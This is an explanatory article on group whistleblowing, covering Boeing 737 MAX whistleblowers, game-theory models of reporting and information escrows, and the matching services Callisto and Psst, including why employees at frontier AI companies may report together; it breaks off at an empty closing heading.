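# Group whistleblowing: how employees with the same concern can report together

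## What is group whistleblowing?

Group whistleblowing is whistleblowing by two or more insiders who coordinate what they disclose, to whom they disclose it, or when. Some groups are colleagues who plan a disclosure together. Others start as strangers. An intermediary, usually a lawyer or nonprofit, notices that several people have brought it the same concern about the same employer and offers to connect them. The more familiar kind of whistleblower acts alone, as Ed Pierson did.

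Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built its 737 airliners. In the summer of 2018 he told the head of the 737 programme that rushed work was putting the aircraft at risk and that Boeing should stop the production line, but the line kept running. Two 737 MAX aircraft from the factory crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Pierson later said that contact with colleagues elsewhere in Boeing might have brought "a more comprehensive picture of what was going wrong" to light sooner, and that a collective approach could have saved lives. Nora Trapp quotes the remark in an account of software that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for Psst, a nonprofit that matches whistleblowers who have similar concerns. Pierson sits on Psst's board, so the remark is partly an endorsement.

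Other people at Boeing had raised concerns too. Davin Fischer, a mechanic at the same factory, also pushed back against the pressure to build faster, and says that Boeing demoted and then fired him in 2019, according to OPB's *Another Boeing whistleblower says he faced retaliation for reporting ‘shortcuts’* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) names two more: Curtis Ewbank, who filed an internal ethics complaint about the design of the MAX, and Martin Bickeboeller, who complained internally about suppliers to a different aircraft, the 787. Other pilots and engineers raised concerns that never reached the aviation regulator, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

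It is much less clear whether finding each other would have changed the outcome. Ewbank filed his complaint seven weeks after the second crash. The three also had different concerns, as Pierson worried about the pace of the factory, Ewbank about the design and Bickeboeller about the supply chain. Pierson already knew of people nearby who agreed with him. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, Pierson (2019) told a House committee that many employees at the factory had voiced similar concerns, and he had offered to point accident investigators to witnesses who could back him up. But he could not see what concerns employees had elsewhere in the company.

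### Whistleblowing and its channels

Whistleblowing is a current or former insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. This is close to Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's 1985 definition, which *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life* (Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove, 2026) describes as widely used. Near and Miceli's definition covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices", so it is not limited to crime. The International Organization for Standardization's guidelines for employers, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), go further and define wrongdoing as any act or omission that can cause harm, including a risk to public health and safety, even if the harm has not happened yet.

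Pierson used nearly every reporting channel. He first reported internally, with an email to the programme's general manager in June 2018, a meeting in July and, after he had retired and the first aircraft had crashed, letters to the chief executive and the board. After the second crash he went to regulators and to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents. The agency replied that his concerns fell outside its role in the crash investigations. He then testified to the legislature. By the time of a second *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2024), to a Senate subcommittee, he had also talked to the press, published technical reports and started a podcast. This order is typical. Lewis and colleagues note that people who report outside an organisation have often tried inside it first. Regulators are a middle step between an internal report and a public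 one.

A whistleblower also chooses how much the recipient learns about their identity. ISO distinguishes open reports, where the name is no secret, from confidential and anonymous ones. The recipient of a confidential report knows the name but shares it only with those who need it, unless the whistleblower consents to more or the law requires it. The recipient of an anonymous report never learns the name. This matters because a court can order a recipient to hand over a name only if the recipient has it. But an investigator cannot easily question an anonymous whistleblower who has left no contact details, so Psst asks even its anonymous users for a contact address that does not identify them.

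Members of a group can decide separately whether to reveal their names to a lawyer, to a regulator, and to each other. For example, two engineers might both give their names to one lawyer but stay anonymous to each other and to the regulator who reads their accounts.

### How a group forms

The simplest groups form among people who already trust each other. Two people who share an office find that the same thing bothers them, compare what each has seen and agree on what to do. They can check each other's memory before anyone outside hears of it. But their reach is limited because people who work side by side tend to know the same part of the organisation, and sounding out the wrong colleague can stop a group from forming. Shortly before he retired, Pierson passed his emails with the general manager to several colleagues, hoping that they would keep watch on the problem. He trusted them, but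 nobody had yet agreed to disclose anything.

An intermediary can match people who report similar concerns separately. According to TIME magazine, someone who does not want to act alone can deposit a concern with Psst and ask its lawyers to do nothing unless somebody else comes forward with a similar one. If that happens and both consent, Psst can bring the two together. They can also agree to proceed without being introduced. By default, Psst contacts matched depositors separately and keeps their identities from each other, so a depositor may never learn who the other was.

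Two people who never learn each other's names are still a group if they share a lawyer and both let the lawyer combine their accounts or time them together, because the lawyer is then coordinating their reports. If each takes legal advice but acts separately, they are individual whistleblowers, even though they have the same lawyer.

Groups can also grow after a first disclosure, when other insiders see it and add what they know. They already know who is listening and have seen what happened to the person who went first. This matters because the first person to report bears most of the risk, so those who would gladly report second may never get the chance. Psst's founders call this the first-mover problem. Mark MacGann, who disclosed more than 100,000 of Uber's records, has admitted to waiting many months for other concerned colleagues to step forward, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce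 the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

The seven aviation whistleblowers in the Senate report are a borderline case of group whistleblowing. Five people from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, gave the Senate Commerce Committee information that shaped a safety law passed in December 2020. That law extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Two more people, one from the FAA and one from the engine maker GE Aviation, came forward after it passed. All seven agreed to be named in the same report, which is a limited form of coordination, but they had contacted the committee separately, on different dates, and its staff put their accounts side by side.

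### Where the boundary runs

Suppose three engineers at a carmaker each write to the same regulator about the same faulty brake, and none of them knows about the others. Each engineer is a whistleblower, but this is not group whistleblowing, because they did not coordinate. Their reports may still be more useful to the regulator than if they had conferred, since no engineer's account could have influenced another's. If an investigator then puts the engineers in touch and they prepare a joint statement, they become a group at that point.

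Two nurses who agree to write to the hospital's board on the same morning are a group because they have coordinated the timing and the recipient, even if each writes her own letter and neither reads the other's. An accountant who gives files to a journalist is acting alone, even if four colleagues guess who the source is and keep quiet. A clerk who reads about the accountant in the newspaper and sends a separate tip to the police is also acting alone, unless the two have agreed on who will say what.

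The people who coordinate must also be insiders. In December 1998 Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, sent a 34-page letter and some 600 pages of documents to the president of the Green Party in the European Parliament. *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (De Maria, 2008) rightly treats the case as an alliance between a whistleblower and a protest group, but it was not group whistleblowing, because van Buitenen was the only source. *Networked Whistleblowing, Counter-Hegemony and the Challenge to Systemic Corruption* (Munro and Kenny, 2023) examines the growing role of such support networks. Outside supporters can lend a whistleblower credibility and a platform, as Kate Kenny describes in *Why Public Whistleblowers?*, the introduction to a book on people whom official channels have failed, but they cannot supply a second account from inside the organization.

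Whistleblowing is better distinguished from protest by what people pass on than by how many of them there are. De Maria would reject the term "group whistleblowing" because he sees whistleblowing as something a person does alone and protest as something people do together, though he recognizes that people move between the two. When 200 employees sign an open letter asking their company to slow down, they express an opinion, and the letter's weight comes from the signatures. If the same letter reveals that the company skipped a safety test, the signatories who knew about the test and agreed to reveal it are whistleblowers as a group. One way to tell is to check whether the letter, without the names and the demand, still contains a fact that the reader could not have had before.

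A union demand usually concerns the members' own pay or treatment, but in practice it can overlap with whistleblowing. In April 2024, a union at Boeing complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, over two engineers who monitored the company's safety practices on behalf of the FAA. The union said Boeing had retaliated by giving both engineers identical negative evaluations (Fortune, 2024). The complaint was about how Boeing treated its staff, but it arose from a safety matter, and someone could easily have reported both to the authorities together.

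A class action is a lawsuit in which a few plaintiffs seek a remedy on behalf of many people with the same injury. Unlike group whistleblowing, it doesn't require any of them to be insiders or to know anything hidden. Whistleblowers sometimes become witnesses in class actions.

### What its supporters claim for it

People who report together are commonly said to have fuller evidence, share the risk, and be harder for their employer to identify. Much of the case for group whistleblowing comes from Psst, a nonprofit with a service to promote. Psst argues in its fundraising pitch on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, that collective action spreads the risk of whistleblowing and increases the impact of what people disclose. These claims need testing, and each can fail for different reasons.

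One argument for group whistleblowing is that people who have each seen part of a problem can combine their evidence into a complete account. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, describes this as bringing forward "a stronger story as a group". The argument holds if their information comes from separate sources, because five people who heard the same rumour in the same meeting provide little more evidence than one.

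The claim about risk rests mainly on experience. Jennifer Gibson, the lawyer who co-founded Psst, told TIME that whistleblowers who came forward as a group tended to fare better than those who came forward alone. *Whistleblowing as disclosure injustice* (Kenny and Batishcheva, 2025) provides some academic support, with its finding that "collective shields" help speakers whom others are slow to believe or support. But each person's risk does not fall in proportion to the size of the group. An employer that can punish one person can often punish two, which is what happened at Boeing if the union's account of the evaluations is right.

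Gibson illustrates how a group can protect its members from identification with the example of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies. She said that because there were several of them, Microsoft could not immediately tell who had supplied the information and go after one individual. This protection depends on how many other people could have known the same things. It also conflicts with the first benefit, because the more detail a group puts together, the fewer people could have provided it. Each new member also adds to the risk that someone might reveal who was involved.

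### Why AI companies are a special case

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Outsiders can see only part of what they do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they disclosed. The average scores were 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The report draws a parallel with the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Trade secrecy also limits what outsiders can see, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as one reason to turn to whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker,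 2026) also describes whistleblowers as a promising way to uncover breaches of AI rules.

Technology firms increasingly restrict information sharing between teams, Jones reports, which makes it harder for one employee to judge the whole of a possible harm. Gibson told GIJN that people come for help with "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle", which are important but not enough to risk everything for. This is the best argument for AI employees to pool their accounts. The same restrictions also mean that only a handful of people may have read a given document, so it can be traced to whoever shared it.

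Much of what employees fear would also break no law. A company might shorten its safety tests to meet a launch date, or release a model whose dangers it does not understand. Either could be wrongdoing under ISO's definition. But when Jones wrote in August 2025, legal protection was unclear and often applied only if the company had broken a specific law, and most of those laws were older than modern AI. An employee may therefore have to judge how serious a risk is without a statute to measure it against. It then helps a good deal to find a second person who has separately reached the same judgment, even before anyone discloses anything.

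Money can discourage employees from reporting together. Employees with very high salaries have more to lose if they lose their jobs, and where employees hold shares in the company, a scandal can cost all of them at once. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research that people behave more dishonestly as a group when they stand to gain together, and suggests that a rise in a frontier AI company's market value could be such a gain. If so, the colleagues an employee knows best also have a reason to keep quiet. Groups of trusted co-workers may then be the hardest to form at these companies, although they are the easiest to form elsewhere.

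## Why do people with the same concern stay silent?

Two employees who both want a problem fixed, and would be willing to report it together, can still each stay silent because neither knows what the other will do. Reporting alone is dangerous, and reporting together is much less so. Owning shares in the company is another reason for employees to keep quiet.

Game theorists call a simple version of this first-mover problem the stag hunt. Two hunters who can't communicate each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to bring down, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Whistleblowers are usually in a worse position than the hunters. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) points out that a victim of harassment often doesn't know who the other victims are, or whether there are any.

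Ayres and Unkovic, whose main example is sexual harassment at universities, give two reasons why it is easier to be the second person to complain. The first person faces more retaliation, because it is one person's word against another's. People may also be unsure whether what happened to them was wrong. A student may wonder whether a professor's lingering hug crossed a line, and feel quite differently after hearing that other students objected too. The same doubt is likely for an engineer who has seen one skipped test and can't tell whether it mattered.

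### A game with two witnesses

Suppose that Ruth and Omar, engineers at the same company, have each noticed the same danger, and each values action on it at 6 (all numbers here are illustrative). A lone report leads to action 20% of the time and brings the reporter retaliation and stress, a harm of 5, so it is worth 0.2 × 6 − 5 = −3.8 to the reporter. If both report, action follows 70% of the time and the harm to each is 2, so each gets 0.7 × 6 − 2 = +2.2. If neither reports, each gets 0. If only one reports, the other suffers no retaliation or stress but still benefits if the report works, which is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

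| Ruth's payoff | Omar reports | Omar stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth reports | +2.2 | −3.8 |
| Ruth stays silent | +1.2 | 0 |

It is stable for both engineers to stay silent, because if Ruth expects Omar to say nothing, reporting would lower her payoff from 0 to −3.8. It is also stable for both to report, because if she expects him to report, staying silent would lower her payoff from 2.2 to 1.2. Both engineers prefer the second outcome, but nothing in the game moves them from silence to reporting.

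Ruth should report only if she is very confident that Omar will too. If she thinks he will report with probability p, reporting is worth 2.2p − 3.8(1 − p) to her and silence is worth 1.2p. The two are equal when p is about 79%, so even if she thinks there is a 75% chance that he will report, she does better to stay silent.

If Ruth and Omar could talk safely, a promise to report together would be enough. Neither would gain by breaking it, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other. But they have no safe way to find out whether they share the same concern.

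### What an escrow changes

In an information escrow, an intermediary holds a report and passes it on only when preset conditions are met. Suppose that Ruth and Omar can each deposit a report with a lawyer who opens nothing until two reports match. If Omar deposits, Ruth gets 2.2 by depositing and 0 by staying out, because the lawyer won't open his report alone. If he doesn't deposit, she gets 0 either way. Depositing is therefore never worse for Ruth than silence, and it is better if there is any chance that Omar deposits, whereas before she needed to be 79% confident that he would report too.

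This result assumes that depositing an account is no burden, but writing a careful one takes time, and some people find it frightening. If that burden lowers Ruth's payoff by 0.2, depositing is worthwhile for her only if she thinks the chance of a match is above 9%. Many people with a concern may have no reason to think a match is that likely, since it requires a second witness who has heard of the same service and trusts it.

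A leak is a more serious problem. Suppose there is a probability q that the employer learns of Ruth's deposit while it is still unmatched, in which case she loses the full 5 and nobody acts on the concern. Depositing is now worth 2.2p − 5q(1 − p), where p is the chance that Omar deposits. With a 1% risk of a leak, she should deposit if p is above about 2%. With a 10% risk, p has to be above about 19%. If she thinks a match has only a 5% chance, she should deposit only if the risk of a leak is below about 2.3%. The risk also grows the longer a report waits, so a service with a 1% chance of a leak each year has nearly a 10% chance over ten years.

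Free-riding is the other complication. It can't happen with two witnesses and a threshold of two, because no report opens unless both witnesses deposit one. But suppose a third engineer, Lena, has seen the same danger, and a third report would change neither the odds of action nor how much each author loses by reporting. If Ruth and Omar have both deposited reports, Lena gets 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 by staying silent and only 2.2 by joining. If only one of them has, the reports open only if Lena joins, and joining gains her 2.2.

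None of the three can see what the others have done. If they all follow the same strategy, it settles where the gain from making the difference balances the waste of being surplus:

2.2 × P(exactly one other deposits) = 2 × P(two or more others deposit)

With three witnesses, each then deposits about 69% of the time and the escrow opens about 77% of the time. With ten, each deposits about 15% of the time and the escrow opens only about 46% of the time, so the danger is less likely to come out even though more people know about it.

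That is probably too pessimistic, because extra accounts usually help. If Lena's account raised the chance of action to 90% and cut each person's cost to 1, joining would be worth 4.4, and she would join. People also rarely know how many other witnesses there are, so they can't count on others to report. Raising the threshold to three would remove Lena's temptation to leave it to the others, but then any one of the three could prevent the escrow from releasing the reports by not joining.

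### The original proposal

Ayres and Unkovic describe several kinds of escrow, some already in use. In a shared-interest escrow, two people each tell an intermediary that they want something from the other, and the intermediary reveals their interest only if it is mutual. At Yale in 2004, 773 people submitted 5,143 "crushes" before a graduation dance, and the system found 856 couples. About thirty US states ran a similar register for adopted children and their biological parents. These schemes don't always work. When Nebraska let parties to lawsuits deposit settlement offers, they deposited 252 offers and settled only one case.

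An allegation escrow, which nobody had yet put into practice, would hold a complaint until a set number of people had complained about the same person. Matching complaints is harder than matching crushes on a dating service, where users know exactly who has to reciprocate. Someone with an allegation doesn't know who else has a complaint about the same person, or whether anyone does. The fear is also different, because depositors are afraid of the accused, not of each other.

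Ayres and Unkovic also suggest suspicion escrows, for people who think something is wrong but aren't sure. Their example is a group of friends who each suspect that a married acquaintance is having an affair. The intermediary would tell the other spouse only if enough friends shared the suspicion and the spouse had asked to know. This may be the more useful idea for whistleblowers, because an employee often sees only part of a problem.

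Proponents claim three main benefits for allegation escrows. More people come forward, since nobody has to go first. A depositor can't know whether an earlier complaint exists, so investigators have less reason to suspect that one person copied another's account. And the escrow keeps a record made soon after the events, even if it isn't released for years.

Psst waits for matched people to consent, but Ayres and Unkovic would send their complaints straight to the authorities, because letting depositors decide after a match would attract people who only want to learn who else has complained. They also slightly favor barring people from withdrawing a deposit for one or two years, though a depositor could turn it into an ordinary complaint at any time. Their version gives each depositor more assurance that the other won't back out, but many employees might prefer Psst's because it lets them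 refuse at the last moment.

### How an escrow can backfire

An escrow can also hold back complaints that people would otherwise have made openly. Without one, an engineer who values action at 30 would report alone, because 0.2 × 30 − 5 = +1. But if she sees a 10% chance of a match, depositing is worth 0.1 × (0.7 × 30 − 2) = 1.9, so she deposits instead. Assuming nobody would have joined her lone report, the chance of action falls from 20% to 7%.

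Ayres and Unkovic tried to estimate the balance by simulating professors who each harass one to four students. In the main version, 10% of victims complain directly, and 20% of the rest complain after seeing someone else do so. Adding an escrow with a threshold of two attracts 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent, but also 5% of those who would have complained directly.

| Students harassed | Chance of investigation without escrow | With escrow |
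|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Weighted average | 27.3% | 31.2% |

The escrow helps most against the worst offenders, but it slightly protects offenders with a single victim. About 74% of deposits are never matched, and this rises to 97% with a threshold of three. The benefit disappears if most victims would have spoken up anyway. When 70% complain directly, the escrow lowers the average chance of investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%.

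These figures show how the mechanism works and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Ayres and Unkovic got their inputs by informally asking professors and students, and their model leaves out false complaints. The useful result for whistleblowing is that an escrow is worth having where most people stay silent and more than one person is likely to know about the problem.

False deposits are a harder problem than the simulation suggests, because the safety that encourages honest people also encourages liars. Someone might invent a complaint, collude with a friend, or deposit a fake report to find out whether a real one is waiting. In a company, the employer has the most obvious motive to do the last of these. A fake report could release Ruth's deposit and leave her as exposed as if she had reported alone. Ayres and Unkovic would have the intermediary check that depositors belong to the institution,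 read the reports before releasing them, and reject any that look dishonest. This gives the intermediary a lot of discretion, and depositors have to trust it.

Honest complaints deposited with the intermediary can still be poorly matched. One student might report that a professor demanded sex in return for a grade, while another reports that the same professor told crude jokes in a lecture. If the intermediary releases these complaints together, the first student is still nearly alone in making the more serious charge. Ayres and Unkovic accept that the intermediary will sometimes misjudge which complaints to release together.

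They also admit a disadvantage for the accused, who may have to answer a detailed record of events they barely remember. They propose letting people deposit their own account of an incident in case someone complains later, but a person facing a wholly invented charge would have had no reason to deposit one. Authorities might also take lone complaints less seriously once matched ones become common, which would hurt anyone who was the only witness.

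### Why open secrets stay secret

The simulation takes the number of people willing to report as given. *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2020) instead derives it from what people believe about each other. In its model, a large number of employees work for one manager, and each has a private experience that varies in severity. They all decide at the same moment whether to report, and those who report tell the truth as they see it. Someone in authority is more likely to punish the manager when more employees report. Each reporter bears a fixed burden and gets a benefit that grows with the severity of their experience. If the manager escapes punishment, reporters also suffer retaliation, and the harm from it grows with severity too.

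There is then a single level of severity above which people report:

x* = c / (ω − β(1 − γ/2))

Here c is the fixed cost, ω the benefit per unit of severity, β the retaliation per unit of severity, and γ the chance of punishment if everyone reports. Take c = 6, ω = 3, β = 2 and γ = 1. An experience with severity below 2 isn't worth reporting even if everybody else reports, and one above 6 is worth reporting alone. Between 2 and 6, whether it's worth reporting depends on what the others do. If everyone had an identical experience in that range and knew it, it would be stable for everyone to report and also for everyone to stay silent, as it is for Ruth and Omar. But when experiences are private and differ even slightly, only one outcome is stable, and people report only if the severity of their experience is at least 3.

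Someone whose experience is just above 2 would report only if she were sure that nearly everyone else would. But some people have probably had a slightly milder experience, below 2, and will never report, so she stays silent. Someone with a slightly worse experience can work this out and stays silent too. The same reasoning applies to progressively worse experiences up to 3, where a person expects about half of the others to report, which is just enough for her to report as well.

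Now suppose that nearly everyone has had an experience of about 2.5. If they all reported, each would gain 2.5 × 3 − 6 = 1.5. They all know roughly what the others have been through, yet almost nobody reports. Cheng and Hsiaw call this an open secret. They show that, in general, people under-report if and only if misconduct is widespread. They define under-reporting as a situation in which a lower bar for reporting would make some employees better off and none worse off. A lone victim who stays silent doesn't count, because there is nobody to coordinate with.

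In an appendix, Cheng and Hsiaw consider a limited number of employees. With the same numbers and only two employees, the bar falls from 3 to 2.4, because each report makes more difference to the outcome. They also consider the case where silent employees benefit when others get the manager punished. If that benefit is 1 per unit of severity, the bar in the large group rises from 3 to 4, so free-riding increases silence here as well.

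Publicity lowers the bar for reporting if it leads people to believe that misconduct is more common than they thought. Each then expects more people to report, even though their own experience hasn't changed. Rewards for successful reports can also lower the bar. In this example, a reward equal to the harm from retaliation would lower it to 2, the same as if there were no retaliation.

The model fits harassment better than a safety problem at a company, because victims of the same manager each have a separate experience, while engineers may all have read the same test report. The model also assumes that everyone acts at once, so nobody can wait to see what happens to the first person who reports, which is a large part of what real whistleblowers do.

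In the published version, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022) add confidential "holding tanks", another name for escrows. They find that a holding tank can encourage reporting or discourage it, by "raising the bar to access reports". Rotman Insights Hub's *Game theory shows why sexual misconduct is underreported* explains that people may again be unsure whether their report will lead to action. This doesn't contradict the game between Ruth and Omar, because there depositing has no downside and the only alternative is silence. Once a deposit takes effort, or replaces a report that someone would have read immediately, a high threshold can put people off.

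### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A conditional pledge applies the same principle to a public statement. Someone drafts the statement, people sign it in confidence, and it is published only if enough of them sign. Crowdfunding sites that charge backers only if a project reaches its target work the same way. For two people, the payoffs are the same as in an escrow. If Ruth signs and Omar doesn't, the statement isn't published and Ruth has lost nothing.

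A pledge needs an organiser, who has to write the text and show it to colleagues before anyone has signed. That person still faces the first-mover problem, because any colleague who sees the draft could pass it to management. An escrow needs no organiser inside the company, and two strangers can use it without approaching anyone. The drawback is that a depositor has to trust someone else to judge whether two reports are about the same thing, whereas people who sign a pledge know exactly what they are joining.

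A pledge is better suited to a shared opinion than to scattered evidence, because most signers can't vouch for a fact that only a few of them know. A leak also does more damage, since one list exposes everyone who has signed. Free-riding is a risk whenever far more people sympathise than need to sign, though signing takes less effort than preparing a full account.

Organisers also have to decide whether to show how many people have signed. A rising count reassures hesitant employees, but if it stays at four, they may conclude that nobody else cares. A visible count also lets management see how much support there is.

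People could also set their own conditions. Ayres and Unkovic consider an escrow in which each depositor chooses the smallest group they would report with. They imagine five people who choose 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. Nothing opens after the third deposit, although that person asked for only two, because no one else would accept a group that small. Nothing opens after the fourth either. The fifth deposit completes a group of four who would all accept that size, so their reports can go forward while the person who wanted 99 keeps waiting. Ayres and Unkovic decided against using this for allegations because depositors would struggle to understand why meeting their own condition wasn't enough. Ayres and Unkovic also expected it to produce fewer investigations overall. It may work better for a pledge, where everyone signs the same text and the organiser only has to find the largest group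 whose members would all accept its size.

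## How does a matching service work, and how likely is a match?

Callisto, a US nonprofit, opened an allegation escrow in 2015 for university students who wanted to report a sexual assault. Psst's founders loosely modelled their service on it, according to GIJN. Callisto has had about ten more years than Psst to collect data, so its figures are the best guide to how often people who wait for a match get one.

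### Callisto

The first version, Callisto Campus, let a student write a time-stamped record of an assault and then keep it to herself, send it to her university, or enter the offender's identity into a matching system. If she chose matching, the university would hear about it only if another student named the same person. Universities paid for the software, and their Title IX offices, which handle complaints of sex discrimination under US law, held the key to the reports. A match therefore went straight to those offices, much as Ayres and Unkovic had proposed.

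Twelve colleges and a theatre used the system in 2017–18, according to Callisto's *2017-2018 Academic Year Report*. About 9% of the undergraduates with access had visited the site since its launch, though in that year the share ranged from 1.5% at one campus to 35% at another. Of the people who opened an account, 62% completed a record. Users entered about 30% of completed records into matching and sent 14% to the university. Of the records in matching, 10% had been matched since 2015, and 15% were in the latest year. If each person wrote one record, then out of every 100 people with an account, about 19 entered matching and two or three found a match.

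Callisto also said that survivors who visited its site were six times as likely to report as those who didn't. Survivors who look up a reporting tool are probably already closer to reporting, which may explain much of the difference.

Callisto ended its partnerships with universities in 2019. Its chief executive, Tracy DeTomasi, explained why in *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)* (Harris, 2023). Title IX offices had little money and didn't want to be the first to try something new. Many students didn't trust the offices, and many offices didn't want to uncover offenders because that could cost the university a great deal. An employer that ran a matching service for its own staff would have the same conflict of interest.

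The replacement, Callisto Vault, deals with survivors directly. It reached its first campuses in 2021, and in October 2023 Callisto opened it to anyone with a US university email address. A user enters the state where the assault happened, her own contact details, and a unique identifier for the offender, such as a phone number or social media handle. When two entries contain the same identifier, the system alerts Callisto's staff, who see a case number, the state and the survivor's university, but no names. An adviser called a legal options counsellor then checks the match, contacts each person separately and connects them only if they agree. A match no longer triggers a report, and the people who match decide what to do.

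The counsellor's check is essential. Offenders often enter their own identifiers, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026), who interviewed DeTomasi. They presumably want to find out whether anyone has named them. Ayres and Unkovic worried about this kind of fake deposit. Other people have uploaded terabytes of data to run up Callisto's costs, so the system no longer accepts attachments.

Callisto says that 15% of entries found a match during the Vault's two-year pilot. Some matches linked people on different coasts, and some involved more than two survivors. DeTomasi told Harris that a third or fourth person often joined a match months after it formed. One student entered her former partner's details nearly two years after he assaulted her, expecting nothing, and had a match within months. According to her statement to Callisto, she and several others from her campus then brought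 a Title IX case together. But Callisto rarely knows what happens after a match, because the secrecy that protects its users makes it hard to follow up with them, so its match rate doesn't measure how often matches lead to action.

A match rate of 15% is well below the 26% in Ayres and Unkovic's simulation and suggests that few victims use the system. Callisto estimates that repeat offenders commit 90% of campus assaults and that each repeat offender harms about six students. If so, a survivor has a 90% chance of having five fellow victims, and the match rate is 0.9 × (1 − (1 − r)⁵), where r is the chance that each of the others has made an entry. The match rate is 15% when r is about 4%. The 4% figure is rough because the estimates rest on a small number of studies, but it is one of the few available for how many people with a shared problem use an escrow.

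In September 2024 Callisto announced that it would probably have to close for lack of money. It survived, and by April 2025 it had accounts at 477 campuses, according to its *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025). A deposit can wait years for a match, and depositors might easily overlook the risk that the organisation holding it could close before then.

### Following a deposit through Psst

Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in September 2024, after working for other organisations that support whistleblowers. During the war in Gaza, Gibson had seen a case in which three people at Meta each knew something about how the company was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and the third with a civil society group. Gibson says in CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), a journalism magazine's profile of Psst, that the story never came out. Psst opened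 its online deposit box, the Safe, on 20 January 2025.

Suppose Ruth decides to use it. The site first asks whether she is on a work computer, phone or network, and tells her to leave if she is, because her employer may already have logged the visit. It also recommends Tor Browser, which hides where a visitor is connecting from. She then describes her concern and chooses whether Psst should send it to its lawyers immediately, keep it encrypted unless it matches another deposit, or store it privately with a date stamp in case she wants it later. The private option wasn't working yet when GIJN wrote about Psst's first year, but the Safe's instructions listed it by August 2026.

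Ruth can tag her deposit with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. Her browser encrypts the text before sending it. Psst's lawyers can still read the company's name and the area of work, so that they can search them by hand for matches. If Omar has left a deposit with similar tags, a lawyer decrypts both to check that they concern the same problem. Psst does this only for people who have asked for advice if there is a match. If Omar had chosen private storage, Ruth would still be waiting for a match even though his deposit was already in the Safe.

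A lawyer then speaks to each of them separately. If they both want to go on, the lawyers examine their accounts, gather documents and work out a strategy with them. The strategy may involve a submission to a regulator, a conversation with members of Congress, or an introduction to a journalist. Ruth could also publish a first-person account alongside a news story, or let Psst pass on the information without naming her. Scorah told CJR that once a story is "a little bit farther along than just another tip", Psst takes it to a reporter who specialises in the subject. Ruth and Omar can each withdraw at any stage.

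Callisto uses software to find a match and a person to check it, whereas at Psst people do both. When the Safe opened, Gibson told TIME that she wanted software to take over the search so that even she would see nothing until there was a match. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes for this in 2025. In early December 2026, Psst's *Safe* page still listed encrypted pattern recognition across deposits as a feature of "upcoming versions".

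### Psst's resources, cases and limits

Psst is small: according to Jones, it had five employees in August 2025. In mid-2026, its *About Us* page listed two of the founders, a staff attorney, a community manager and a law student on a summer fellowship. Only Gibson and the staff attorney were qualified lawyers. The page also advertised a roughly three-month contract for a software engineer to oversee the next version of the Safe.

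Psst's first money came from a Silicon Valley charity and from individual donors, whom the founders declined to name to CJR. Jones says later funding came from a private technology foundation and individuals. These funding sources may put off some depositors, since the people they want to report could be in the same social or professional circles as the donors. First consultations are free, and outside lawyers work either for free or for a share of any award. Psst can also cover court fees, living expenses and security for some insiders, according to AIWI's *Psst.org*, a profile in a directory for AI whistleblowers.

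About 100 people asked Psst for help in its first year, 55 of them through the Safe. Gibson told GIJN that the matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled an anonymous colleague's, and that Psst needed to make the feature better known. A single match would involve two of the 55 people, or less than 4%. This can't be compared with Callisto's 15%, because most people who came to Psst wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

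Psst's best-known cases don't appear to have come from matches either. It began representing a group of former Microsoft employees before the Safe opened. It also helped Attaullah Baig find an employment lawyer. Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, has sued Meta for allegedly ignoring serious flaws in the app. Psst also lists three former employees of the wedding website The Knot, who alleged fraud, and John Williams, who exposed the workings of two American militias. These cases suggest that Psst can support individuals and groups through a disclosure, but they don't show that it can find strangers with the same concern, which is what the Safe was built to do.

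The Safe's security also has limits. Psst's lawyers hold the decryption key, so an opponent could try to get it through the courts, though Psst promises to fight this. Legal privilege doesn't protect against people who ignore the law. TIME notes that a website is somewhat less secure than an app like Signal. A browser downloads the encryption code from the server each time, so someone who took over the server could change the code to copy Ruth's text before encrypting it.

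Psst mainly takes cases from technology companies and government, and refers individual workplace disputes elsewhere. In its first year, it offered the Safe only in English. Psst doesn't take classified information, and the Safe doesn't accept large collections of documents, according to AIWI's *Psst*, an older profile in the same directory. The lawyers therefore have to compare people's accounts before seeing most of the evidence.

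### Advice without a match

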